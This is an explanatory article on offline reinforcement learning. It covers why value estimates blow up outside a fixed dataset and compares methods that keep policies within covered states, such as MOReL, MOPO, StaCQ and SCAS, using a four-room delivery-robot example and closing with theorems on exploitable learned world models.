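# Keeping Offline Reinforcement Learning Within the States Its Data Covers: Protection Against Model Errors and the Cost in Missed Goals

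## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what it means to stay within it

Offline reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed collection of past experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, called an agent, learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. An offline agent can't experiment, so it must learn, for example, to treat patients better using only a hospital's treatment records, or to drive better using only the logs of human drivers. The approach suits fields where experiments are dangerous, such as medicine and traffic, or slow and expensive, such as robotics.

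Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the behavior recorded in the data, the agent has to act differently, but its predictions are least reliable where it does. Many methods therefore keep the agent near the situations in the data. This limit protects it from its false predictions, but can also keep it from reaching a better result just outside the data.

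### States, actions and values in a building with four rooms

A delivery robot works in a building with four rooms. A and B are side by side, C is below A, D is below B, and doors connect neighbouring rooms. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the room the robot is in. An *action* is a choice open to the robot, here up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A *reward* is a number that follows each action. The robot receives 10 for entering D, where the charger is, and 0 for every other move. Entering D also ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities for several actions, to each state.

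Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. The agent aims to maximize its expected *return*, the sum of its discounted rewards. A *value function* predicts the return. The most important one here is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

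The robot does not have to finish an episode to improve its estimate of Q. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the standard one-step update is:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′.

The move right from C into D sets Q(C, right) to 10. A move down from A into C would then set Q(A, down) to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each update passes value back one step from the reward, so the estimate for one move depends on the estimate for the next.

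Suppose the dataset is fixed and contains two recordings. In the first, the robot went right from A to B and then left, back to A. In the second, it went right from C to D and collected the reward of 10. Together the recordings include every room but only three of the twelve possible moves (no moves start from D, because reaching it ends the episode).

### Why errors survive

In realistic problems Q is a neural network, which outputs a number for every action in every state, whether or not the training data contained that action. Suppose it outputs 30 for pushing up against the wall in B, although no return in this building can exceed 10. The update for the recorded move from A to B uses the maximum value in B, which is now 30, and sets Q(A, right) to 27. The update for the recorded move back to A then raises Q(B, left) to 24.3, so the error has spread to moves that the data does contain.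 A policy that always takes the highest-valued action moves from A to B and then pushes against the wall forever, for a return of zero.

A robot that could act would soon correct this. It would push, stay in B and receive nothing, and the update would cut the 30 to 27, then to 24.3, until some other action had the higher value. Overestimates can help such a robot, because they send it to places it knows little about. A robot learning offline never tries the push, so nothing corrects the 30.

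Value estimates can become too high even when their errors average zero. If four actions are each worth 9 and the network estimates them at 7, 8, 10 and 11, the average is right but the maximum is 2 too high. Every update uses such a maximum, so random noise turns into a steady upward bias, usually called *value overestimation*.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying fault *extrapolation error*. It occurs when the update relies on a state-action pair that is missing or rare in the dataset. They traced it to three related causes. The pair may be absent from the data. In a stochastic environment, a finite dataset also gives the wrong frequencies for what follows an action. And training weights each pair by how common it is in the data, when it should weight it by how often the new policy will use it.

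Their most telling experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One agent learned by acting, and its every step was stored. A second agent ran the same algorithm on the same stored data at the same time, but never acted. The second agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while those of the first held steady. The gap arose because only the acting agent collected data with its own policy, which let it keep correcting that policy's mistakes. Poor data cannot explain the gap, since both agents learned from identical data. The passive agent also failed to learn when given expert data, as it soon moved to actions the expert had not taken.

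### A wrong model or a wrong value

Many offline methods add a *learned model*, a network trained on the dataset to predict the next state and reward. The agent then practises on *rollouts*, sequences of imagined steps that the model generates, so it can try going down from A without moving the real robot. But the model adds a second possible source of error, and the two are hard to tell apart because either one produces a high predicted return and a poor real one.

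The model itself may be wrong. Suppose it predicts that pushing up in B carries the robot through the wall into D. A correct calculation from this false prediction gives the push a value of 10, so the policy will learn to push. This is *model exploitation*, in which the policy gets a high predicted return from the model's errors at the expense of real return.

Value estimates can be wrong even when the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. Developers keep rollouts short because prediction errors accumulate with every imagined step, so some states appear only as the last state of a rollout. Suppose there is a fifth room next to B that neither recording entered, and every rollout starts in a recorded room and lasts one step. The imagined robot can enter the fifth room but never acts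 there, so no update ever corrects that room's value, even though the updates for B use it.

Sims and colleagues told the two errors apart by comparing value estimates with the rewards in the model's rollouts. On data from a simulated two-legged walker, the estimates climbed past 10 billion. With their discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to a hundred times its size, so estimates that large would need rewards of around 100 million per step. The rewards in the rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as in the true simulator, so inflated rewards from the model could not have caused the explosion. As the paper acknowledges, the finding comes from benchmarks on which learned models are very accurate. The balance between the two errors may differ where models are worse.

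### Limits on actions, on pairs and on states

One way to avoid both errors is to limit what the policy may do, and the limit can attach to different things.

An *action restriction* allows, in each recorded state, only the actions that the dataset contains for that state. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the allowed actions as those whose frequency in the data, given the state, exceeds a small threshold. A state missing from the dataset has no allowed actions, so the rule gives no guidance to a robot that reaches one.

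A *state-action restriction* is stricter, because every pair of state and action that the policy meets should be in the data. Suppose a third recording shows the robot going left from C and slipping into a stairwell, where the log stops. An action restriction permits going left from C because that action was recorded there, but a state-action restriction rules it out because the data contains no action taken from the stairwell. The two restrictions are nearly equivalent when the environment is deterministic and every recording runs to the end of its episode.

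A *state restriction* drops the condition on actions and keeps the one on states. The robot may take an action that isn't in the recordings, provided it leads to a recorded state. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) uses this restriction. It assigns values to moves between states, Q(s, s′), and takes the maximum only over next states that are in the dataset and can be reached in a single action.

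In the four-room example, a robot that starts in A under the state-action restriction can only move right to B, and from B only left to A. It shuttles between the two rooms and earns nothing, although the data contains a rewarded move into D. Under the state restriction, it may also go down from A to C. Neither recording contains that move, but C appears in the data, and the recorded move right from C leads to the charger. The value of starting in A rises from 0 to 9 with no new data. Hepburn and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze with four recorded trajectories. Their rule led to the goal from all 57 recorded states, while the state-action rule did so from only 11.

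To use the extra freedom to move from A to C, the robot must predict that going down leads to C. This is easy in a grid, but in most other settings it requires a learned model. A state restriction can therefore introduce model errors that a state-action restriction avoids.

### Which goals a state restriction permits

The effect of the restriction on what an agent can achieve depends on where the goal lies and also on what lies in between.

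In the building as described, D is a covered state, and the robot can get there from A by *stitching*, joining parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. A state restriction permits this, and even the tighter rules do when two recordings share a state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) gives an example from a small grid world where only 3.1 per cent of the randomly collected episodes succeeded. One algorithm earned more reward than the best episode in the dataset, which it could only have done by combining parts of several episodes.

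Suppose the upper rooms were walled off from the lower ones, so that the only way down ran through a corridor E that neither recording entered. A strict state restriction would then keep the robot upstairs for good, even though D and its reward of 10 are still in the data. Checking only whether the data contains the goal can miss this problem. Che (2025) makes the related point in *A Tutorial* that reinforcement learning needs different coverage from ordinary prediction, since the agent must also know the path to the reward.

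Finally, add a room F one door to the left of A, with a reward of 50 and no recorded visits. A strict restriction still forbids the agent from entering F. Below, a *goal outside the data* means either a target that is itself uncovered, like F, or one that the agent can reach only through uncovered states, like D behind the corridor.

Lifting the restriction would not by itself take the robot to F. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the recorded behaviour never visits a state that the best policy needs, the dataset holds no information about what to do there, and no algorithm can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour in that region. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming, for the rest of their tutorial, that the data covers the high-reward regions well enough.

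That assumption leaves out the cases in which the restriction does harm. A network trained on many buildings might correctly predict that a corridor like E connects two rooms, and a strict rule would discard the prediction. Ni and colleagues object on similar grounds to *pessimism*, the practice of treating whatever the data does not contain as bad. They argue that an action's absence from the dataset is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence that the action is poor. How much the agent loses by staying within the data therefore depends on how accurate its predictions are outside the data, which it cannot check offline.

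### Where the data ends

With only four rooms, each room is either covered by the data or not. A real robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it will almost never return to exactly a recorded state. *Covered states* must then include those close enough to the data for predictions to be reliable, and someone has to decide how close that is. Hepburn and colleagues, for instance, count a recorded state as reachable if one network can propose an action for getting there and a second network predicts that the action will lead to a state within a small tolerance of it.

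Other estimates rely on uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains several models on the same data and uses a threshold on their estimated uncertainty as an approximate boundary. With a suitable network design, the threshold reliably separated out the regions of severe error. Where the boundary lies also depends on the data. Models trained on narrower datasets went wrong sooner in long rollouts than those trained on more varied ones. A person can't easily check the boundary by eye because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* points out, coverage is hard to picture in many dimensions.

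An agent can leave the data even when the boundary is well placed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways this can happen once the agent is deployed. The policy may still choose an unfamiliar action, because training enforces the limit imperfectly. Chance in the environment may start the episode in an unfamiliar state, or lead to one even from a known state and a known action. And something external, such as wind or a person in the way, may push the agent off course. Typical offline training never updates the policy in unfamiliar states, so the agent's behaviour there is uncontrolled and can take it further from the data.

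Levine and colleagues show how fast this can add up, using a result about a policy that learns by imitating perfectly labelled examples. If the policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in its training data, the best possible upper bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If it could also collect correct labels in the states it visits, the bound would grow only with Hε. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 100 mistakes in the first case and one in the second. One mistake can take the agent outside its data, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds and it may keep making mistakes until the end.

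Staying within the data therefore depends partly on returning to it after straying. In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) gave a real robot arm a separate recovery policy, which estimated how densely the training data covered each region and used that estimate to steer the arm back whenever it strayed. With this policy, the robot completed manipulation tasks that it failed using imitation alone.

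## The main ways of holding a policy to covered states

To keep a policy on covered states, an algorithm needs an estimate of where coverage ends and a rule for what happens when the policy goes past that point. The algorithm can end the rollout, subtract from the reward, lower the estimated value or push the policy back towards the data. Every such method has at least one setting that controls how strict it is, and every one goes wrong when its coverage estimate is wrong.

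### Stopping at unknown moves

*MOReL* (2020) introduced an algorithm of the same name, which alters the learned model so that leaving the data never pays. MOReL trains an *ensemble*, a group of networks that all predict the next state. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where recordings are plentiful, training pushes them towards the same predictions. Elsewhere nothing does, and their predictions usually drift apart. The size of the gap, or *ensemble disagreement*, therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty. MOReL uses the largest gap between any two networks:

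disagreement(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

Here fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that network i predicts, and the bars stand for the distance between two predictions.

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, MOReL marks the pair (s, a) as unknown. In the altered model, every unknown pair leads to an artificial state, HALT, which the agent cannot leave and where each step gives a reward of −κ. HALT is therefore worth −κ/(1 − γ), or −10 with κ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

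When the robot in room B pushes up against the wall, one network may predict that it stays in B and another that it passes through the wall into D. This disagreement is large, so in the altered model the push leads to HALT and is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. A false value of 30 for the push cannot last, because the imagined robot now tries the push and the update replaces that value.

The threshold controls how strict the rule is. With a very low threshold, MOReL marks nearly every unrecorded move as unknown, which amounts to a state-action restriction. A higher threshold allows unrecorded moves whenever the networks' predictions are similar. If all the networks predict that going down from A leads to C, the robot may go down. It may even enter a room that no recording contains, provided the networks make similar predictions there. A larger κ makes the agent avoid routes with even a small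 chance of ending in HALT.

Disagreement among the networks is an imperfect measure of model error. The networks may disagree in a region where their average prediction is accurate, and MOReL then blocks a usable route. Similarly, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that predictions can be highly uncertain even for recorded state-action pairs if a tiny difference in the action leads to a very different outcome. It is more dangerous when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Networks with the same design and data can share a mistake, and their disagreement is zero if they all predict a door where there is a wall.

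### Charging for uncertainty

A stop treats a move as either safe or forbidden. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put a price on uncertainty instead, by subtracting an *uncertainty penalty* from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The function u estimates how wrong the model may be about the state-action pair, and λ sets how much that estimate lowers the reward. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the model's rollouts with r̃ as the reward.

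Suppose corridor E leads from B to D, the rest of the lower floor lies behind a wall, and the moves into and out of E each have an uncertainty of 2. With a penalty of λ times the uncertainty, entering the corridor from B is worth −2λ + 0.9 × (10 − 2λ), or 9 − 3.8λ. With λ = 1 the value is 5.2, and the robot goes through. With λ = 3 it is −2.4, and the robot stays upstairs and earns nothing. With the same estimates, MOReL would forbid the corridor if its threshold were below 2 and allow it without a penalty if the threshold were above 2. Yu and colleagues see the main advantage of a penalty over a stop as letting the policy take a few risky actions and then return to a region where the model is reliable.

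In the theory behind MOPO, setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward, guarantees that the penalized return is no higher than the real one, provided u never underestimates the model's error. In the building, this gives λ = 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. Here u measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong next states, so an error of 10 per cent would subtract 9 points at every step. A penalty of that size would keep the robot out of the corridor even with a fairly good model. Nobody can calculate the true error offline, so Yu and colleagues leave λ to the user. It should be larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it.

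In the original MOPO, each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest spread that any network predicts. If five networks all make the same prediction with the same wide spread, the penalty is high even though they don't disagree. Later descriptions are often unclear about what u measures. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, which is meant to capture *epistemic* uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Lu and colleagues added other ensemble-based measures to MOPO in 2022.

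The distinction matters for coverage. A robot may have crossed a slippery floor a thousand times, and its next position may still be unpredictable. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove. The original u penalizes that floor heavily even though the data covers it well, whereas disagreement would be low. A network can also predict a narrow spread in a room that is missing from the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees but defend it by pointing out that it worked in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later trained controllers for real robots with a MOPO-style penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

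The penalty can be used with either known or learned rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original versions of MOReL and MOPO assume a known reward function. An agent with a known reward function can tell that room F is worth 50 even though no recording reached it, and can weigh that reward against the uncertainty of the route. An agent that has to learn rewards from the recordings has no reason to expect a reward in F.

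### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

Ensembles are expensive to train, and distance from the data offers a cheaper substitute. An early version, *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), kept MOPO's formula but based u on a notion of distance that the forward model itself had learned. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses plain geometric distance. The method, Geo-IQL, joins each recorded state and action into one list of numbers and finds its average distance to the ten nearest recorded pairs. The 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest distances carry no penalty. For the others, Wanjari subtracts the cut-off distance and divides by a typical deviation, which gives a score U. The penalized reward is:

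r̃ = r − λ(U) · U

The weight λ(U) rises with U, from half a base setting towards twice that setting. With a base setting of 1, the penalty is 1.25 for a score of 1 and 6.8 for a score of 4, so the penalty for isolated pairs is more than proportional to their distance.

Geo-IQL calculates every penalty once, before training, and looks it up afterwards, which is fast but limits the penalties to recorded pairs. The underlying algorithm, implicit Q-learning, estimates values from recorded actions alone, so there are no unrecorded pairs to penalise. In effect, the method penalises the rarer 70 per cent of the dataset. This helps when rare recordings are unreliable, for instance because a lucky outcome has inflated their value, but hurts when the rare recording is the useful one. If only one run in a thousand shows the robot moving from C to the charger, the move it needs will probably receive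 the largest penalty.

Distance is also a poor guide where outcomes change suddenly. A position a few centimetres beyond the top of a staircase is close to recorded positions, but what happens to the robot there is completely different.

### What a cut rollout is worth

An algorithm can also end a rollout as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. The return the designer assigns after that point determines whether ending the rollout discourages the agent from entering uncertain states.

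HALT is one answer, with a value so low that the agent avoids the cut. Fang and colleagues assign zero instead. Their method uses an *energy function* E(s, a, s′), a network that outputs a low number when s′ is a plausible next state and a high number when it is not. If even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold δ, the rollout ends and the pair keeps only its immediate reward:

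Q(s, a) = r(s, a), if the minimum of E(s, a, s′) over s′ exceeds δ

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state), otherwise

A lower δ cuts more rollouts short. While a rollout continues, the method also applies a MOPO-style penalty, but bases it on how much the estimated values vary across an ensemble of energy functions. Two networks may place the robot at opposite ends of a room, which makes no difference if both positions are equally good. At the top of a staircase, a difference of a few centimetres can matter a great deal. A penalty based on differences in predicted position would be too large in the first case and too small in the second.

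Fang and colleagues combine a penalty based on differences between an ensemble's members with a stopping rule because they trust the ensemble only near the data. Farther from the data, the members may all make similar errors, so the penalty is unreliable and stopping is safer.

This design depends on an accurate boundary, and most of the effort goes into training one. A simulated walking robot has many joint angles and speeds, but only a thin region of their combinations, called a *manifold*, is physically possible. Fang and colleagues first train a network that compresses each recorded next state to a few numbers, five for a one-legged hopper and ten for a two-legged walker, and then restores it. To produce a wrong example, they compress a true next state, disturb the compressed version slightly, move it towards low energy and restore it. The result looks like a real state but isn't the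 one that followed. The energy function then learns to rank the true next state above these wrong examples. Training only against random noise would have taught it to reject little besides absurd states, leaving the boundary too loose.

Zero is a pessimistic value only where ordinary rewards are positive. In a task where every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the charger, wandering forever is worth −10 with γ = 0.9, while a move that ends the rollout is worth −1. A policy trained on these values would head for the edge of the data to end the episode. A designer can avoid this by using the lowest possible value instead of zero.

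The algorithm could also keep the value network's estimate for the last state. This neither punishes nor rewards the agent for leaving the data. But no update ever corrects that estimate, and Sims and colleagues traced exploding values in short rollouts to this problem.

### Moving only to recorded states within reach

The rules so far depend on how reliable a prediction is. StaCQ, an algorithm by Hepburn and colleagues, instead determines which of the recorded states the agent can reach in one action.

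The two networks behind its reachability test both learn from the recorded transitions. The *inverse model* I(s, s′) proposes an action for getting from one state to another, and the *forward model* f(s, a) predicts where an action leads. A recorded state x counts as within reach of s if:

‖f(s, I(s, x)) − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ∞ means that only the coordinate with the largest error is measured, for example one joint angle. The tolerance ε is the largest error allowed. Hepburn and colleagues divide each error by the range of next states that the forward model predicts for a sample of random actions, and they set ε to 0.1. A state therefore passes if no coordinate is off by more than 10 per cent of the distance the agent could cover in one step. Testing every pair in a dataset of a million states would take a trillion comparisons, so StaCQ first uses the same ranges to discard states that are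 obviously too far away.

In its basic, tabular form, which stores a separate value for every pair of states, the method updates values by the rule:

Q(s, s′) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, s′) + α · [r(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, s″)]

Here s″ is any recorded state reachable from s′, and α is the learning rate. The policy then moves to the reachable recorded state with the highest value.

Hepburn and colleagues prove two main results about this tabular version. First, the values converge to those of the best possible policy if the updates visit every state infinitely often, whereas a state-action restriction requires them to visit every pair of state and action infinitely often. In the four-room building, the two short recordings already contain all four rooms, but a state-action restriction would need recordings of all twelve moves. Second, the learned policy is never worse than the one a state-action restriction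 produces. If no additional recorded state is within reach, the two updates are identical. If one is, the maximum has an extra option, which cannot lower it. The small maze with four recorded trajectories is an example of this.

The proofs assume bounded rewards, finite starting values, a discount factor below 1 and deterministic transitions. The first three assumptions are mild, but the argument depends on the fourth, because a value attached to a move from s to s′ makes sense only if the agent can choose to arrive in s′.

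Suppose the floor between A and C is slippery, so that going down from A leads to C nine times in ten and otherwise to a fall with a reward of −50. The state restriction values the move at 9, as if the robot were certain to reach C, but its real value is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1. If the recordings also contain a safe route from A worth 6, the state restriction picks the slippery floor and does worse than the tighter rule, which would keep the robot on the safe route. The theorem still holds formally, because it defines a state as reachable only if some action leads there with certainty. A forward model that predicts the average outcome cannot check that condition.

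StaCQ itself is a neural version, and the theorems do not cover it. Its reachability is an estimate, and a third network has to supply rewards for moves that no recording contains. It also replaces the ban with a pull. The policy maximizes

w · Q(s, f(s, π(s))) − ‖f(s, π(s)) − x*‖²

where π(s) is the policy's action and x* is the best recorded state within reach. A larger w gives more weight to value and less to staying near x*, so w is a second control on strictness. Hepburn and colleagues chose a different base weight for each simulated robot, from 1 for the hopper to 10 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. They also add random noise to each action before the forward model sees it, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit small errors in that model.

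A more basic weakness is that the reachability test checks whether two networks agree with each other, without checking either against the world. If a wall separates A from C but no recording includes a collision with it, the inverse model may propose going down and the forward model may predict arrival in C. The test then passes, and the robot walks into the wall. Because both networks learned from the same data, they will often make the same errors of this kind.

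### Lowering values where the data is thin

A policy goes where its values are high, so an algorithm can also change the values directly. Earlier work had done this for actions. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, lowers the value of whatever actions the current policy prefers at recorded states and raises the value of the actions in the data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, add a counterpart for states. Their algorithm, PessORL, includes this term in the quantity that training minimizes:

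b · (average Q at unfamiliar states − average Q at recorded states)

Minimizing it lowers values at unfamiliar states and raises them at recorded ones. The weight b sets the strength of both effects. In the building, rooms E and F would lose value and rooms A to D would gain. Unlike a stop, this also helps a robot that has already strayed. In HALT all actions are equally bad, while under PessORL the values around a robot in E are higher in the direction of the recorded rooms.

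PessORL finds unfamiliar states by training an ensemble of forward models and measuring how much their predictions vary over the actions the current policy would take. It weights each state by this variance multiplied by e^V, where V is the state's estimated value. If two equally unfamiliar states have values of 5 and 3, the first counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much. The weighting concentrates the penalty on unfamiliar states with high estimated values. It also makes the detector's mistakes about low-value states nearly harmless, since the policy would not go there.

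The weight b is hard to set because two aims conflict. Li and colleagues prove that unfamiliar states get lower values on average if b is large enough. They also prove that the learned values never exceed the true ones, provided that b is small relative to the weight on conservative Q-learning and that rewards and transitions are known exactly. Their implementation adjusts b automatically during training. In two maze tasks, the estimated uncertainty was high where recordings were sparse, as intended. However, Li and colleagues suspect that their values were too low for datasets with expert recordings, and they warn that the detector may be imprecise when states have many dimensions.

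Such a uniform penalty also suppresses moves that would have been safe. To avoid this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) penalize selectively in *Beyond Penalization*. Their method, DOSER, uses *diffusion models*, networks trained to remove noise from data, to judge whether an action or a state is familiar. It adds noise to the input, uses the network to remove it and measures the error, which is the distance between the result and the original. Familiar inputs come back nearly intact, so a large error marks an input as unfamiliar. The cutoff is a percentile p of the errors on the dataset itself, so p = 95 counts the 5 per cent of recorded data with the largest errors as unfamiliar, and a lower p is stricter.

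When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, DOSER predicts the next state and compares it with the one that would follow the best of ten familiar actions. If the unfamiliar action's predicted state is itself unfamiliar or has a lower value than the other state, the action counts as harmful, and training pushes the action's value towards the lowest the task allows. Otherwise, the action receives a bonus equal to the difference in value between the two states.

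Going down from A is an unfamiliar action, but it leads to the recorded room C. With values learned only from recorded moves, C is worth 10, and B, where the one familiar action leads, is worth 0. DOSER therefore encourages going down but penalizes a step into the corridor E. The outcome resembles a state restriction, although DOSER produces it by penalizing actions.

The bonus introduces a risk that a uniform penalty avoids. If the forward model wrongly predicts that pushing up in B carries the robot through the wall into D, the predicted state is familiar and valuable, so the method rewards the error. Wang and colleagues check whether the predicted destination is familiar, but a familiar destination doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

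### Training the policy to return

All these methods try to keep the agent in states the data covers, but chance and outside disturbances will sometimes push it out of them. Reichlin and colleagues gave their robot arm a separate policy for that case. In *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) instead train the main policy to return to covered states.

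Small deviations from the states in the data are almost unavoidable. HalfCheetah's starting state has 17 coordinates, each drawn at random from a small range. A benchmark dataset with a million steps contains only about a thousand starting states, so a new episode will almost certainly start in a state slightly different from all of them.

The method creates such deviations on purpose. It takes a recorded state s, adds a little random noise to get ŝ, and lets the policy choose an action there. A dynamics model predicts where that action leads. A second network, which never sees actions, predicts where the recorded behaviour would typically have gone from the undisturbed s. Training then maximizes value on the condition that the two predictions stay close:

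distance(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s)) ≤ η

Here M is the dynamics model and U is the network that predicts the typical next state. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between small sets of samples from each network and set η to 0.05. A smaller η makes the policy return to covered states more exactly. The size of the noise limits how far from the data the policy is trained. The dynamics model predicts only one step at a time, so its errors have little chance to accumulate.

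Mao and colleagues raise two objections. The method has no way of its own to suppress unfamiliar actions, so it has to borrow conservative Q-learning for that purpose. It also steers the agent back to typical recorded states whether or not they are any good, which is a serious fault when much of the data comes from poor behaviour. Their own method, SCAS, gives each recorded transition from s to s′ a weight according to how much value it gains, and maximizes the average of:

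exp(α · [V(s′) − V(s)]) · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

The logarithm is high when the policy's action at the disturbed state ŝ is likely to lead to s′. With α = 1, a recorded step that gains one point of value counts about seven times as much as a step that loses one. With α = 0, all recorded steps count equally, so the policy returns to both good and bad states. Because the term uses recorded transitions, SCAS doesn't need a network to predict the typical next state.

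The same term also restricts actions. Mao and colleagues prove that, at undisturbed recorded states, the policy that maximizes it takes only actions the data contains there, whether transitions are deterministic or random. The term therefore discourages a robot in A from going down to C, because no recording shows that action in A, even though C is a covered state. This makes SCAS stricter at recorded states than StaCQ, which permits this kind of stitching. The policy's overall objective also includes estimated value, so the policy can still choose unrecorded actions.

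The table compares the methods by what they rule out and by how they can misjudge coverage.

| Method | What it forbids or discourages | What it still allows | How its coverage estimate can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop: *MOReL* | Any move on which the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold | Unrecorded moves and states, free of charge, if the predictions agree | The networks share an error, or differ where their average is accurate |
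| Reward penalty: Yu and colleagues | Nothing outright, but each uncertain step costs reward | Short crossings of uncertain regions when the reward beyond is large enough | The predicted spread reflects randomness instead of missing data, or is narrow in unseen places |
| Distance penalty: Wanjari | Rare recorded moves | Common recorded moves at no cost | A rare recording may be reliable, and a nearby state may behave very differently |
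| Rollout cut by energy: Fang and colleagues | Moves without a plausible next state, which lose all later reward | Unrecorded moves with a plausible next state, at a price if value estimates vary | A wrong next state looks plausible, or a valid one has high energy |
| Reachability: Hepburn and colleagues | Unrecorded next states (strictly in the tabular version, by a pull in StaCQ) | Unrecorded actions that lead to recorded states | The forward and inverse models share an error, or chance decides the outcome |
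| Lower state values: Li and colleagues | High values at unfamiliar states | Unfamiliar states whose value stays high despite the penalty | Ensemble variance becomes imprecise in many dimensions |
| Selective penalty: Wang and colleagues | Unfamiliar actions with an unfamiliar or less valuable predicted result | Unfamiliar actions with a familiar and equally good or better predicted result | A false prediction lands on a familiar state and earns a bonus |
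| Return to the data: Zhang and colleagues | Next states far from those typical of the data | Different actions that lead to similar next states | The dynamics model is wrong at disturbed states, or the deviation exceeds the training noise |
| Return with action suppression: Mao and colleagues | Failure to return after a deviation, and unrecorded actions at recorded states | Recorded actions, with a preference for those that gain value | As in the row above, and wrong value estimates also steer the agent to poor states |

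## What is proved about exploiting an imperfect model

The methods above all assume that a policy will exploit the learned model's errors unless something stops it. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues prove a version of that assumption. Almost any error in a model makes it rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and the size of the error and the length of the task limit how bad the misranking can be.

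### Two policies in the wrong order

Write J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the return that the learned model predicts. The model is exploitable, relative to a reward function and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Suppose the delivery robot starts in A. One policy goes down to C and then right into D, which has a return of 9 both in the building and in the model. Another pushes up against the wall in A, and the model falsely predicts that this carries the robot into D. The push has the highest predicted return, 10, but the lowest real return, 0.

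This definition is broader than the usual meaning of model exploitation because it doesn't require any prediction to be too high. If two routes are worth 9 and 6 and the model predicts 5 and 6, an agent will choose the worse route because the model underestimates the better one, even though its prediction for the worse route is exactly right.

A model can be wrong about every policy and still rank them all correctly, for instance if every prediction is 3 points too low. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, show that the error in a predicted gap between two policies equals the difference between their prediction errors, so any error they share cancels. They tested 45 policies on each of two simulated robots, one running and one walking. The model's ranking scored 0.96 and 0.80 against the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical order.

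### Why almost every model error can be exploited

The theorems exclude two uninteresting kinds of model. A model is *trivial* on a set of policies if it predicts the same return for all of them, and *equivalent* to the real environment if it gives them the same ranking as the real environment.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues begin with the set of all non-stationary policies, which may act differently in the same state at different times. On this set, every learned model is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to a non-trivial environment. The proof uses an argument from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) about agents that train on a wrong reward function instead of a wrong model.

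Suppose one policy is best both in reality and in the model, with a real return of 10 and a predicted return of 8, and another is worst in both, with returns of 0 and 2. The robot can mix them by picking one at random at the start, the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. The mix has an expected return of 10λ in reality and 2 + 6λ in the model. Now take a third policy with a real return of 6 and a predicted return of 4.4. It matches the mix with λ = 0.6 in reality, but the mix with λ = 0.4 in the model. The mix halfway between, with λ = 0.5, has an expected return of 5 in both, so the third policy is better than this mix in reality but worse in the model. There is always a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order like this, unless each policy matches the same λ in the model as it does in reality, in which case the two rankings are identical.

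This works only if the robot remembers the coin flip. Skalse and colleagues let a non-stationary policy depend on its whole history, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues let it depend only on the current state and time step, so the borrowed proof strictly requires the broader definition.

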